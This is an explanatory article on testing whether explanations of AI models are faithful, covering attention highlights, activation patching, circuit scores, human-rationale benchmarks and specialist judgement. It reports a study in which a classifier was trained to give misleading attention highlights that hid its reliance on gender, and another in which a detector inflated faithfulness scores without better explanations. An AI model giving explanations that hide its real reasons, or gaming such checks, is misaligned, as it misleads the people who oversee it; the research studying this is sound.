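# Checking whether explanations of AI models are faithful, using expert judgement and known circuits

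## What is a faithful explanation, and what can it be compared with?

An explanation of an AI model is faithful if it accurately describes the computation that produced the model's output. Most current models are neural networks, which compute an output through millions or billions of arithmetic steps, without producing a record of reasons that a person could read. Researchers have devised many methods for explaining these outputs, but they have no list of the model's true reasons to check the explanations against. Instead, they compare an explanation with a reference, such as the reasons people would give for the same decision or a mechanism that somebody deliberately built into the network.

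An experiment with job classifiers shows why explanations need to be checked. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models to read a short biography and decide whether its subject was a surgeon or another kind of physician. Most surgeons in the data were men, and the team made gender an even better clue by keeping only a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians. One model got 96.4% of biographies right. When the team hid words such as "she" and "Mr", accuracy dropped to 93.3%, so some of the right answers depended on gender.

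The team then showed three graduate students a series of predictions with the supposedly important words highlighted. The highlights followed the model's attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to the sum from which the model makes its prediction. In the ordinary model, about half of the attention fell on gender words, and the students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. The team had trained another model with a penalty for putting attention on gender words. Its highlights fell on harmless words such as "medicine", and the students judged that gender had influenced none of its predictions. This model was just as accurate, because information about gender could leak into the representations of neighbouring words before the attention step. The students rated its misleading highlights 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary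 model's highlights. The panel was small, and the highlights came from two separate models rather than from one model with a true and a false explanation, but the students could not have seen the bias from what they were shown.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness, and most later work uses this distinction. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg worried most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning.

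A faithful explanation of a flawed model should reveal the flaw. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME, the researchers deliberately trained a poor classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, and 10 of the students trusted it. After the students saw which parts of each image had driven the prediction, that number fell to 3. The researchers could tell that the explanations were right because they had planted the flaw themselves.

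Language models pose the opposite danger, because they write fluent reasons for whatever they answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people often found such reasons persuasive even when the answer was wrong. A wrong answer can also come with a completely faithful explanation, so the correctness of the answer doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful either.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so it will always be possible to find an input on which it disagrees with the model. They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which requires a way to measure it. But Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that common measures can rank the same two explanations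 in opposite orders. Two of the measures they discuss are sufficiency, which is the drop in the model's confidence when it sees only the highlighted words (smaller is better), and comprehensiveness, which is the drop when those words are deleted (larger is better). Suppose a model is 90% confident. With only the words in highlight A it is 88% confident, and without them 85%, because other words carry the same evidence. For highlight B the figures are 60% and 40%. A does better on sufficiency (a drop of 2 points against 30), but B does better on comprehensiveness (50 points against 5). Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle such choices, and that they have to be made according to what the explanation is for.

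### What an explanation can look like

Researchers who test faithfulness work mainly with four forms of explanation. One is the rationale, the part of an input that a person or a method marks as the reason for a decision, such as the highlighted words in the biography experiment. Rationales are easy to read, perhaps misleadingly so. Even when a system first chooses a few words and then predicts from those words alone, the highlight can be unfaithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) points out that the choosing stage could settle on an answer and pass it along through the position of the highlights. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to guess such systems' decisions from the positions alone, with every word removed. On news articles in four categories, it was right 35% to 42% of the time, where chance is 25%. The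 positions therefore carried some information about the decisions, though this doesn't prove that the systems used it.

One kind of explanation is a circuit, a set of a network's components and the connections between them that together carry out a task. Researchers also describe single components in ordinary language. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example "This MLP retrieves factual knowledge about Paris". A language model can also produce an explanation when a user asks why it gave an answer. This explanation usually names no components, so researchers need another way to test it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation of this kind should help an observer predict what the model will answer when the question changes slightly.

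### The parts of a transformer

Understanding circuits and component descriptions requires some knowledge of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long running list of numbers for each token. This list, called the residual stream, passes through a series of layers, each with two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer transforms the numbers at each position separately, and researchers often find stored facts in MLP layers.

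Every component computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back to it. Leaving aside some rescaling, the final state of the stream is therefore a sum:

final state = initial token values + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

The model converts the final state at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

Each component takes in the sum of everything that earlier components added, so any earlier component can directly affect any later one. Each of these possible connections is an edge. *GKnow* (2026), a study of how language models handle gender, used models with seven and eight billion parameters, in which 10,000 edges made up less than 1% of the total. A circuit keeps a small fraction of the edges, and the explanation is the claim that these edges produce the behaviour being explained.

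### Ablation and activation patching

To test such a statement, researchers change part of the network and check how the output changes. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Ablation removes one component's contribution by replacing its activation (the numbers it outputs) with zeros, with its average over many texts, or with its value on another input. If the model stops answering "Rome" when researchers replace an MLP layer's output with zeros, that layer mattered, but it may have mattered for many reasons. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that the model has to detect, among other things, that the sentence is in English and that it states a fact about a location.

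Activation patching narrows the question by taking the replacement from a sentence that differs in one respect:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the activations of its components.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and record how far the logit for "Rome" exceeds the logit for "Paris".
3. Run the Colosseum sentence again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved value from the Louvre sentence.
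4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for every other component of interest.

If the gap between the logits shrinks from 3.0 to 0.5, the component carries much of the information about which landmark the sentence names. If the saved activations had come from the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro", the same procedure would have picked out components that deal with language. A patching result therefore applies to one contrast between inputs and may not hold for others.

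The direction of the patch matters too. Putting Louvre activations into the Colosseum run tests what the model needs to keep answering "Rome", while putting Colosseum activations into the Louvre run tests what is enough to produce "Rome". Suppose either of two attention heads can do the job alone, and each is patched separately. The test for necessity misses both heads, because the other still works when one is knocked out, but the test for sufficiency finds both, because inserting either one produces the answer. If the job requires both heads together, the test for necessity finds them and the test for sufficiency misses them. Real models contain something like the redundant pair. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that take over when ablation disables another head. In one study this made up for about 70% of the loss, which makes the disabled head look less important than it was.

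Even how researchers corrupt a sentence can change their findings. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) looked for the MLP layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model. When they corrupted a landmark's name with random noise, the measured effect had a clear peak in the middle layers, two to five times as high as when they swapped in another landmark's name. They suspect that the noise pushes the model into states it never enters in normal use, and they recommend swapping names instead.

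### Scoring a circuit

Ablation also gives the standard measure of a circuit's quality. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much of the model's performance on the task survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that look inside models, write the circuit faithfulness score as

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

Here m measures performance, typically the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over many prompts. Suppose the full model (nothing ablated) scores 3.0, the empty model (everything ablated) scores 0, and the circuit scores 2.7. Then f = (2.7 − 0) / (3.0 − 0) = 0.9, so the circuit preserves 90% of the performance. The zero point of f is the empty model's score, which depends on the kind of ablation. If the replacement values came from the Louvre sentence, the empty model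 would give "Paris" the higher logit and might score −3.0. A circuit that still scored 2.7 would then have f = 5.7 / 6.0 = 0.95.

The score can also rise above 1, since a circuit may leave out components that push the model away from the right answer. Mueller and colleagues found researchers using the score for two different purposes. One is to find the components that help with a task, in which case a higher score is better. The other is to find every component that matters, in which case 1 is ideal and 1.2 is as far off as 0.8.

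Despite its name, a high f shows only that the circuit preserves the model's behaviour on the test prompts. Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A circuit that answers "Rome" for any Italian landmark will match a model that stores each landmark's city if the prompts cover only landmarks in Rome, but not if they include the Leaning Tower of Pisa. Agreement on a single prompt means very little. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) explains that a tiny circuit can match the full model on one prompt and diverge on almost all others. More prompts help, but they do not remove the problem. *GKnow* reports that a circuit for predicting gender from stereotypes scored higher on a pronoun task than the circuit found for the pronoun task itself. The two tasks may well share mechanisms, but nobody could have used f alone to tell which circuit belonged to which task.

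Ablation also causes a problem by changing the inputs to the components under test. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that four search methods had found in ordinary language models. The team scored each circuit with a measure related to f, based on how close its output probabilities are to the full model's, and separately checked on new prompts how often it gave the full model's answer (or, for one task, a correct answer). In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method, the circuit with the better score did worse on the new prompts. Restoring some of the model's original signals reversed the score's ranking in 96 of 100 cases that the team had selected for this test, which suggests that some circuits score well because they work well with the replacement values. Both measures concern outputs under ablation,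 so neither identifies the true mechanism. If anything, this makes the misrankings a more serious problem for the score, because they are errors about behaviour, which it is supposed to measure.

*MechRL* (2026), in which AI agents search for circuits, adds three checks. Ablating the circuit must destroy the behaviour, a random circuit of the same size must fail to reproduce it, and the circuit should contain the components that people had already identified for the task. Only the last check needs a reference.

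### Two families of reference

Some references rest on human judgement. Annotators mark the words that justify a decision, or specialists judge whether an explanation is right. Such references are available for almost any task people understand, but they don't show whether the model reached its answer in the way people would. Jacovi and Goldberg rejected them for testing faithfulness, arguing that anyone who could judge it would already understand the model. Usage is still unsettled. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes annotators' highlights as possible "ground-truth explanations" in a passage about measuring plausibility.

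Published circuits for ordinary models depend partly on human judgement. They are based on experiments such as patching, but researchers chose the prompts, interpreted the results and decided where each circuit ends.

The other family consists of known mechanisms. Researchers build or train a network to carry out a computation specified in advance, as Mueller and colleagues did for one task in their benchmark, and then count how many of the true edges a method finds. The right answer is known, although more than one circuit may fit the same network. It is not known whether a method that recovers a mechanism people put there would do as well on the mechanisms that ordinary training produces, which may be larger and messier and have many backup components.

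## What does agreement with human-marked reasons measure?

The simplest human reference for a model's rationale is the rationale a person marks when answering the same question about the same text. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) collected many such markings in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets. Its tasks include judging whether a film review is positive, checking a claim against Wikipedia and using a medical article to decide whether a treatment had an effect. In each dataset, people marked the words or sentences that support the right answer. Researchers run a model on these texts, extract a rationale for each prediction and measure how much it overlaps with the human one.

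### Counting the overlap

Take the ten-word review "It is deeply moving from start to finish on Netflix". A person who judges it positive marks words 3 and 4, "deeply moving". An explanation method marks words 4, 5 and 6, "moving from start", so the two rationales share one word. Precision, the share of the method's words that the person also marked, is 1/3. Recall, the share of the person's words that the method found, is 1/2. Token F1 combines the two:

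F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = (2 × 1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 0.4

Intersection over union is the number of words that both the person and the method marked, divided by the number that at least one of them marked, which here is 1/4 = 0.25. ERASER counts a passage as found only if this figure is above 0.5, and researchers then calculate F1 over whole passages instead of words. The method in the example gets no credit by this measure. If it had marked words 3, 4 and 5, the figure would be 2/3 and it would get full credit, because a stray word at the edge rarely changes the meaning.

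Many methods give every word an importance score without setting how many words to highlight. DeYoung and colleagues score these methods by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the highlight grows to include every word the person marked. Suppose the person marked words 3 and 4, and the method ranks word 4 highest, followed by words 5, 6 and 3. The top word alone gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2. Recall reaches 1 with the fourth word, where precision is 2/4. Counted in steps, the area is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2/4 = 0.75. A random ranking scores roughly the share of words that people marked, so a high score can be little better than chance. On the benchmark's commonsense questions, attention weights scored 0.606 and random rankings 0.594.

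Token F1 has the same weakness, since it rises when both sides mark more words. Brandl and Eberle therefore preferred Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024). In the Netflix example, the person and the method agree on seven of the ten words, since both marked one and neither marked six. If they had marked two and three words at random, they would have agreed on 6.2 words on average. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.21, about half the F1 score.

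Brandl and Eberle asked four open-weight language models to highlight the words behind their own answers. On English film reviews, the models' agreement with people was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Agreement between human annotators averaged between 0.62 and 0.85 in the six ERASER datasets for which DeYoung and colleagues measured it, but was only 0.36 among the three people who marked evidence about climate claims for Brandl and Eberle. A method's low score on such data may reflect only how hard the evidence was to mark.

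### Faithful explanations that score zero

Suppose the model has learned a shortcut. Most of the reviews in its training data that mentioned Netflix happened to be positive, so it classes this one as positive because of the word "Netflix". A faithful rationale marks only that word. It shares no words with the human-marked phrase "deeply moving", so its token F1 and intersection over union are both zero. An unfaithful rationale that marked "deeply moving" would get a perfect score on both.

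*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that such comparisons assume an accurate model makes its predictions for the reasons people intended. The biography classifier described earlier is a counterexample, since it was accurate but relied partly on gender. Some researchers instead report agreement to measure plausibility, which is a reasonable aim. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025), for example, suggests that similarity to human rationales can be desirable even when the explanation doesn't match the network's actual reasoning.

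Jacovi and Goldberg rejected human judgement as a test of faithfulness because anyone able to judge it would already understand the model. For the same reason, nobody can supply correct rationales to grade against. Annotators mark what would justify an answer to them, without having seen how the model reached it. Jacovi and Goldberg also pointed out that a good method should explain a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Human rationales usually support the right answer, so they are least useful as a reference when the model makes a mistake. On film reviews, for example, Brandl and Eberle asked the models for highlights only when the models had answered correctly.

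Jacovi and Goldberg extended the argument to experiments that test whether explanations help people make decisions. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights more and so make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would describe what the model had done.

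Results from ERASER show how much agreement can vary even when researchers know which text a prediction came from. In one system, one network selected sentences and another made the prediction from those sentences alone. Token F1 against the human markings was 0.812 for claims about Wikipedia articles but only 0.145 for film reviews, although the system predicted about equally well on both. Part of the gap arises because the system could select only whole sentences, while people had marked shorter phrases in the reviews. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, built a similar system and regarded its faithfulness as guaranteed by the design. They used human volunteers only to test whether the extracted text was readable and whether people could classify a document from it.

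The guarantee covers only the network that makes the prediction, and training the system to imitate people can make its highlights more misleading. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a review whose writer mentions Iran and is disappointed that the film is so short. The selecting network might classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran", but pass the word "disappointed" to the second network because annotators tend to mark such words. The highlight would then match the human rationale, and the second network really would use it, but the highlight would not show that "Iran" had determined the outcome.

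### Independent evidence about the model

Jacovi and Goldberg's argument leaves out partial knowledge of a model. Researchers can establish one fact about a model by experiment without understanding the rest of it. If they have separate evidence that the model uses the reasons people marked, then an explanation method that misses those reasons is wrong about that model, and agreement with those reasons is evidence about faithfulness.

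*BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence of this kind for graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them. Rathee and colleagues linked each item that a network had misclassified to training items from its correct class, then retrained the network. If the network then classified the item correctly, they took this as evidence that it had used the new links. They scored each explanation method on how many of these links it recovered and on how much of each explanation consisted of them. Retraining could have changed a prediction in other ways, so the evidence isn't conclusive, but it is stronger than the common practice of placing a pattern in the data and assuming that the network learned it. They also measured agreement with human rationales, but used it to judge the model, because disagreement between a faithful explanation and a human rationale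 suggests that the model has the wrong reasons.

Grammar can also narrow down what a model could be using. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, studied sentences in which a verb has to match its subject in number. Ordinary word prediction is a poor test here, because a model that continues "At the polling station people" with "vote" has probably used "polling station" as well as "people". Ding and Koehn therefore replaced the model's last layer with one that predicts only whether the verb is singular or plural. A saliency method passed if the noun it ranked highest had the same number as the predicted verb, even when the model predicted the wrong number.

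With a transformer on newspaper sentences, the simplest method, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in each word, passed 55% of the time, about what random scores would achieve. SmoothGrad, which averages the same measurement over many noisy copies of the input, passed 84% of the time. The new last layer restricts what the model predicts but doesn't establish where the information came from. A model could pick up the grammatical number from "these" or "they" and ignore the nouns. Ding and Koehn themselves presented the test as a measure of plausibility.

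The reply to Jacovi and Goldberg therefore holds, but it depends mostly on the evidence about the model. Once an experiment has shown which words a model relies on, researchers can grade explanations directly against that result. Human markings, including those by specialists, remain useful mainly for suggesting which words to test.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The usual alternative is to query the model itself. DeYoung and colleagues did this with comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two measures introduced earlier. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the text x, and let r be the rationale:

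comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

If a rationale is faithful, the model's confidence in its original prediction should fall a lot when the rationale is removed (high comprehensiveness) and only a little when everything else is removed (low sufficiency). For methods that only rank words, DeYoung and colleagues calculate both scores with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results for each.

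Suppose the model with the shortcut is 90% confident that the Netflix review is positive. Its confidence is 55% without "Netflix" and 85% with that word alone, so the rationale "Netflix" has a comprehensiveness of 0.35 and a sufficiency of 0.05. Its confidence is 88% without "deeply moving" and 60% with that phrase alone, so that rationale has a comprehensiveness of 0.02 and a sufficiency of 0.30. "Netflix" scores better on both measures, even though it got zero for agreement with the person.

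The two kinds of test also ranked methods differently in practice. LIME, which estimates each word's importance from the model's predictions on altered copies of the text, had higher comprehensiveness than attention weights on all seven ERASER datasets. Attention weights agreed better with the reasons people marked on five of the seven. On film reviews, attention weights scored 0.417 for agreement (area under the precision-recall curve) and 0.129 for comprehensiveness, while LIME scored 0.280 and 0.187. LIME may have an unfair advantage on comprehensiveness, because it alters the text in a similar way to the test.

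### Testing the human rationales

If human rationales were a gold standard, they should also score well on these measures. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) tested this in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, using six datasets that covered personal attacks on Wikipedia, two kinds of film review, reading comprehension, fact-checking, and logical relations between sentences. On each dataset they trained four types of model, from logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to RoBERTa, a transformer. They then deleted either the words that people had marked or all the others, and recorded the change in the model's confidence. They reversed the sufficiency scale so that 1 is the best score on both measures.

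RoBERTa was generally the most accurate model. Its comprehensiveness scores for the human rationales were between 0.3 and 0.5, so it often kept much of its confidence even without the words people had marked. On five of the six datasets, the human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for the older methods, logistic regression or random forests. A more accurate model therefore doesn't necessarily need only the words people mark.

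Human-marked words can score poorly for several reasons. One annotator marked the release date of an album but not its title, and the date alone was almost useless to the model (sufficiency 0.005). Another marked only one of two insults in a comment, and the other insult was enough for the model, so comprehensiveness was 0.001. In a pair of sentences about a man on a couch, an annotator marked "sits" in one and "laying" in the other as contradictory. Comprehensiveness was 0.999, but sufficiency was only 0.002. Carton and colleagues see this as a problem with the measure, because the two words should be enough and the model had failed to learn the rule. The scores could also correctly describe this model, which depended on those words but also needed the rest of the text.

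Some high scores are just as misleading. When a Wikipedia comment contained no personal attack, annotators marked nothing. RoBERTa also predicted "no attack" when it received an empty text, so in one case an empty rationale got a sufficiency of 0.971. Carton and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the scores. With S for sufficiency on their scale:

normalised sufficiency = (S(rationale) − S(empty text)) / (1 − S(empty text))

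An empty rationale now scores 0. After this correction, the rationales for harmless comments were barely more informative than no text.

The measures also track the model's confidence, not its accuracy. Given only the human rationales, RoBERTa scored 0.77 for sufficiency on the logical-relations dataset, and its accuracy fell sharply. On the reading-comprehension dataset it scored 0.85, and its accuracy rose even though it was less confident. The team also trained new models on the rationales alone. In four of the six datasets, these did better on rationale-only text than the models trained on full texts. Some of the apparent failures must therefore come from the models' unfamiliarity with fragments, not from gaps in the human markings.

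Newer models vary in the same way. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested human rationales on four transformers of similar size. When given only the rationale, BERT generally became less confident, while ModernBERT, a later version of the design, on the whole became more confident, even though the human markings were the same for both. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency mostly captures the effect of the surrounding text, which each model uses differently. A human rationale may justify the right answer and still poorly describe how a particular model reached it.

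### Conflicts between the measures

Measures that query the model avoid the annotators' assumptions, but they bring in others. The proof by Shanklin and colleagues that such measures can conflict also covers infidelity, which treats importance scores as predictions of how much the model's output will change when somebody alters the input. Infidelity is the average squared error of those predictions. In their example, a model uses four features and gives an output of 20 when all are present. Removing feature 1 alone lowers the output by 12, and removing feature 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1. Three explanations assign different importance to the features, and their two highest-ranked features serve as the rationale:

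| Importance of features 1 to 4 | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Explanation A exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, so its infidelity is zero. But features 1 and 2 on their own give an output of only 1, which makes A the worst of the three on sufficiency. B is best on sufficiency and C is best on comprehensiveness. Any two of these measures rank some pair of the explanations in opposite orders.

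Shanklin and colleagues argue that better measurement wouldn't remove the conflict, because a highlight can mean either that the prediction depended on certain words or that those words were enough to produce it. Their main example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to give the principal reasons. The official guidance allows lenders to find these reasons by comparing the applicant either with people who only just passed or with all applicants, and the two comparisons could give different reasons for the same refusal. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions.

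### Raising the scores without better explanations

The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) interprets higher comprehensiveness as greater faithfulness. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that the score can rise while the explanations stay the same. In front of a text classifier, they placed a detector trained to distinguish complete texts, highlighted words alone, and texts with the highlighted words removed. For a complete text, the system returned the classifier's normal answer, so the predictions and highlights stayed essentially the same. For the highlighted words alone, it reported full confidence in the predicted class, and for the text without them, it reported no confidence in that class.

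With the detector in place, the comprehensiveness of attention-based highlights on film reviews rose from 0.18 to 0.89. On yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the comprehensiveness of another method, integrated gradients, rose from 0.03 to 0.73. Sufficiency also improved on average, but by less, because the original classifier was already 86% confident on film reviews when given only the highlights. Even randomly chosen highlights scored 0.65 for comprehensiveness on film reviews with the detector, compared with 0.38 for LIME, the best ordinary method, without it.

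Users submit complete texts, and for them the combined system hardly differs from the original model. Even if it counts as a different model, and the new scores correctly describe how it responds to incomplete texts, those scores depend on how it handles inputs that it would never meet in normal use. Ordinary classifiers contain no such detector, but they too may react to a broken-up sentence in ways that have little to do with the original prediction. Some researchers retrain the classifier on texts with words removed, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar to it. Hsia and colleagues point out that the retrained classifier is no longer the one the researchers set out to explain.

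## Can specialists tell whether an explanation is faithful?

Researchers who explain models in medicine or astronomy have turned to specialists because most people can't identify the relevant evidence, such as a collapsed lung on an X-ray. They have given specialists three tasks: marking that evidence, rating finished explanations, and predicting from an explanation what the model will do. Predictions bear directly on faithfulness because researchers can check them against the model. For example, if an explanation leads a radiologist to expect a different diagnosis once part of the image is covered, researchers can cover that part and run the model. Markings describe the patient and ratings describe the explanation's effect on a reader, so both need separate evidence about what the model did.

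### Marking the evidence

Medical imaging models are often explained with heat maps, which colour the regions of an image that supposedly mattered most to the model. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested seven ways of making heat maps for networks that look for ten findings on chest X-rays, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists drew reference outlines of each finding, and three others outlined the findings independently as a human benchmark for the heat maps. The team outlined the hottest part of each heat map and measured how much it overlapped the reference outline, using intersection over union. They also recorded how often the hottest point fell inside the reference outline.

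All seven methods did worse than the three radiologists. Grad-CAM, generally the best of them, had an average overlap about a quarter lower than the radiologists', and its hottest point landed inside the outline nearly 30% less often. The gap was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Even the radiologists' best overlap with the reference was 0.72, for an enlarged heart. They matched the reference better on where a finding was than on its edges. For four findings, more than 90% of the points they chose fell inside the outline.

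We can't tell from these figures which heat maps are faithful. Saporta and colleagues explain that a poor match could mean that the method correctly showed the model using the wrong part of the image, that the method misrepresented a sound model, or that both were wrong. Their network detected pacemakers, tubes and other devices very well, for example, but the overlap for devices was only 0.16. The network may have recognised them from something else in the image, or Grad-CAM may have blurred them. Grad-CAM produced a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which the team stretched over an image about 2,000 pixels wide, so it could hardly have traced a thin tube.

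Some later researchers score faithfulness separately from agreement with human markings, as *Saliency-Bench* (2023) does for heat maps. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, did so for models that use 48 hours of intensive-care records to predict outcomes such as death in hospital. They used SOFA, a standard clinical score of organ failure, to identify the readings that indicate severe illness, instead of asking clinicians to mark every reading. They then tested how well each explanation method picked out those readings (0.5 is chance). For faithfulness, they measured comprehensiveness by replacing the readings that a method ranked highest with the patient's nearest other values for the same measurement. On one transformer, a method called WinIT matched the clinical score best, at 0.611 compared with 0.549 for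 integrated gradients, but its comprehensiveness was lower, at 0.030 compared with 0.051.

The two aims also conflicted when the team designed its own method, which explains a prediction through recurring clinical patterns found in one layer of the model. When the same transformer predicted deaths, patterns from one layer scored 0.216 for comprehensiveness and those from the next scored 0.091. The team chose the lower-scoring layer because explanations from the higher-scoring one matched the clinical reference hardly better than chance on several tasks. That choice may be sensible for a tool that clinicians have to read. But if the comprehensiveness scores are right, the rejected explanations described the model better, and the model may have been relying on readings that clinicians would consider unimportant.

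### Agreement among specialists

Researchers often defend specialists' judgements by showing that the specialists agree. They can measure this with Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected score that Brandl and Eberle used for highlighted words:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two radiologists look at 100 heat maps from a model that detects collapsed lungs, and decide whether each map highlights the right area. They both accept 45 maps, both reject 45, and disagree about the other 10, of which each accepts five. Their observed agreement is 0.90. Each radiologist accepts half of the maps, so by chance they would both accept 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of them and both reject another 0.25, which makes the chance agreement 0.50. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80, which is high.

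If they had accepted the same 85 maps and rejected the same 5, they would still have agreed on 90 of the 100. But two people who each accept 90% of the maps would agree on 82% by chance, so kappa would be only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

Now suppose the model actually recognises chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, and the heat maps don't show this. The radiologists see the same X-rays and maps as before, so they give the same answers and kappa is still 0.80. Kappa is calculated only from the two radiologists' answers, so a high kappa shows that they judge the maps consistently, however the model reached its predictions.

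Specialists can also agree because they share habits that have little to do with the case. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) used radiologists' eye movements on chest X-rays as a reference for heat maps. Each radiologist's gaze matched the average gaze of the others only slightly better than it matched the general tendency to look at the centre of the image.

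### Rating explanations

Human ratings usually overlook faithfulness, according to the survey *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) deliberately omits fidelity from its rubric because it concerns the internal workings of AI models, and the rubric is meant for anyone to use. Its eight qualities include coherence, conciseness and plausibility. Good ratings also don't guarantee that specialists would use an explanation. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), experts rated computer-generated explanations of diagnoses for plausibility, comprehensibility and completeness. In most cases they would not have used the explanations to explain a decision to a colleague, which seemed at odds with their ratings.

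Rating every explanation by hand is slow, so some researchers ask specialists for general criteria that a program can apply. *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) does this for explanations made up of groups of input features, such as regions of an image. The program scores each group on how well it matches the specialists' knowledge. Each feature then gets the average score of the groups that contain it, and the FIX score is the average over all features. For example, suppose an image has four regions, and a group containing regions 1 and 2 scores 1, a group containing regions 2 and 3 scores 0.5, and region 4 is in no group. The regions then score 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, so the FIX score is about 0.56. Jin and colleagues found that popular explanation methods matched specialists' knowledge poorly.

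Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025), in *T-FIX*, extended the approach to explanations that language models write. Five medical experts, three cosmologists and two psychologists helped to set the criteria for seven tasks, such as predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) from hospital records. One criterion for sepsis is that being over 65 increases the risk. A language model then scores each explanation in four steps:

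1. Split the explanation into separate claims and merge any repetitions.
2. Reject claims that the input doesn't support or that don't explain the prediction.
3. For each criterion, collect the related claims and score them together as a complete match (1), a partial match (0.5) or no match (0).
4. Give each claim its best score under any criterion, then average over all the claims, counting rejected ones as 0.

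Suppose an explanation cites a temperature of 102°F, a raised heart rate, the patient's age of 37 and visible distress. The first two claims together fully match a criterion about signs of inflammation, so each scores 1. The heart rate keeps this score even if it only partly matches another criterion. The age matches no criterion and distress isn't in the records, so each scores 0. The explanation's score is the average, (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5.

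With a plain prompt, GPT-5.2 scored an average of 0.901 when it estimated properties of the universe from maps of matter, but 0.425 on sepsis. Havaldar and colleagues found no consistent relationship between these scores and accuracy across the six models they tested. In a separate check of the scoring steps on 35 examples, kappa values indicated moderate to substantial agreement. The annotators were doctoral students in machine learning whom the specialists had trained. A language model drafted the criteria and the specialists left about 90% unchanged, so the criteria are less independent of language models than they may seem.

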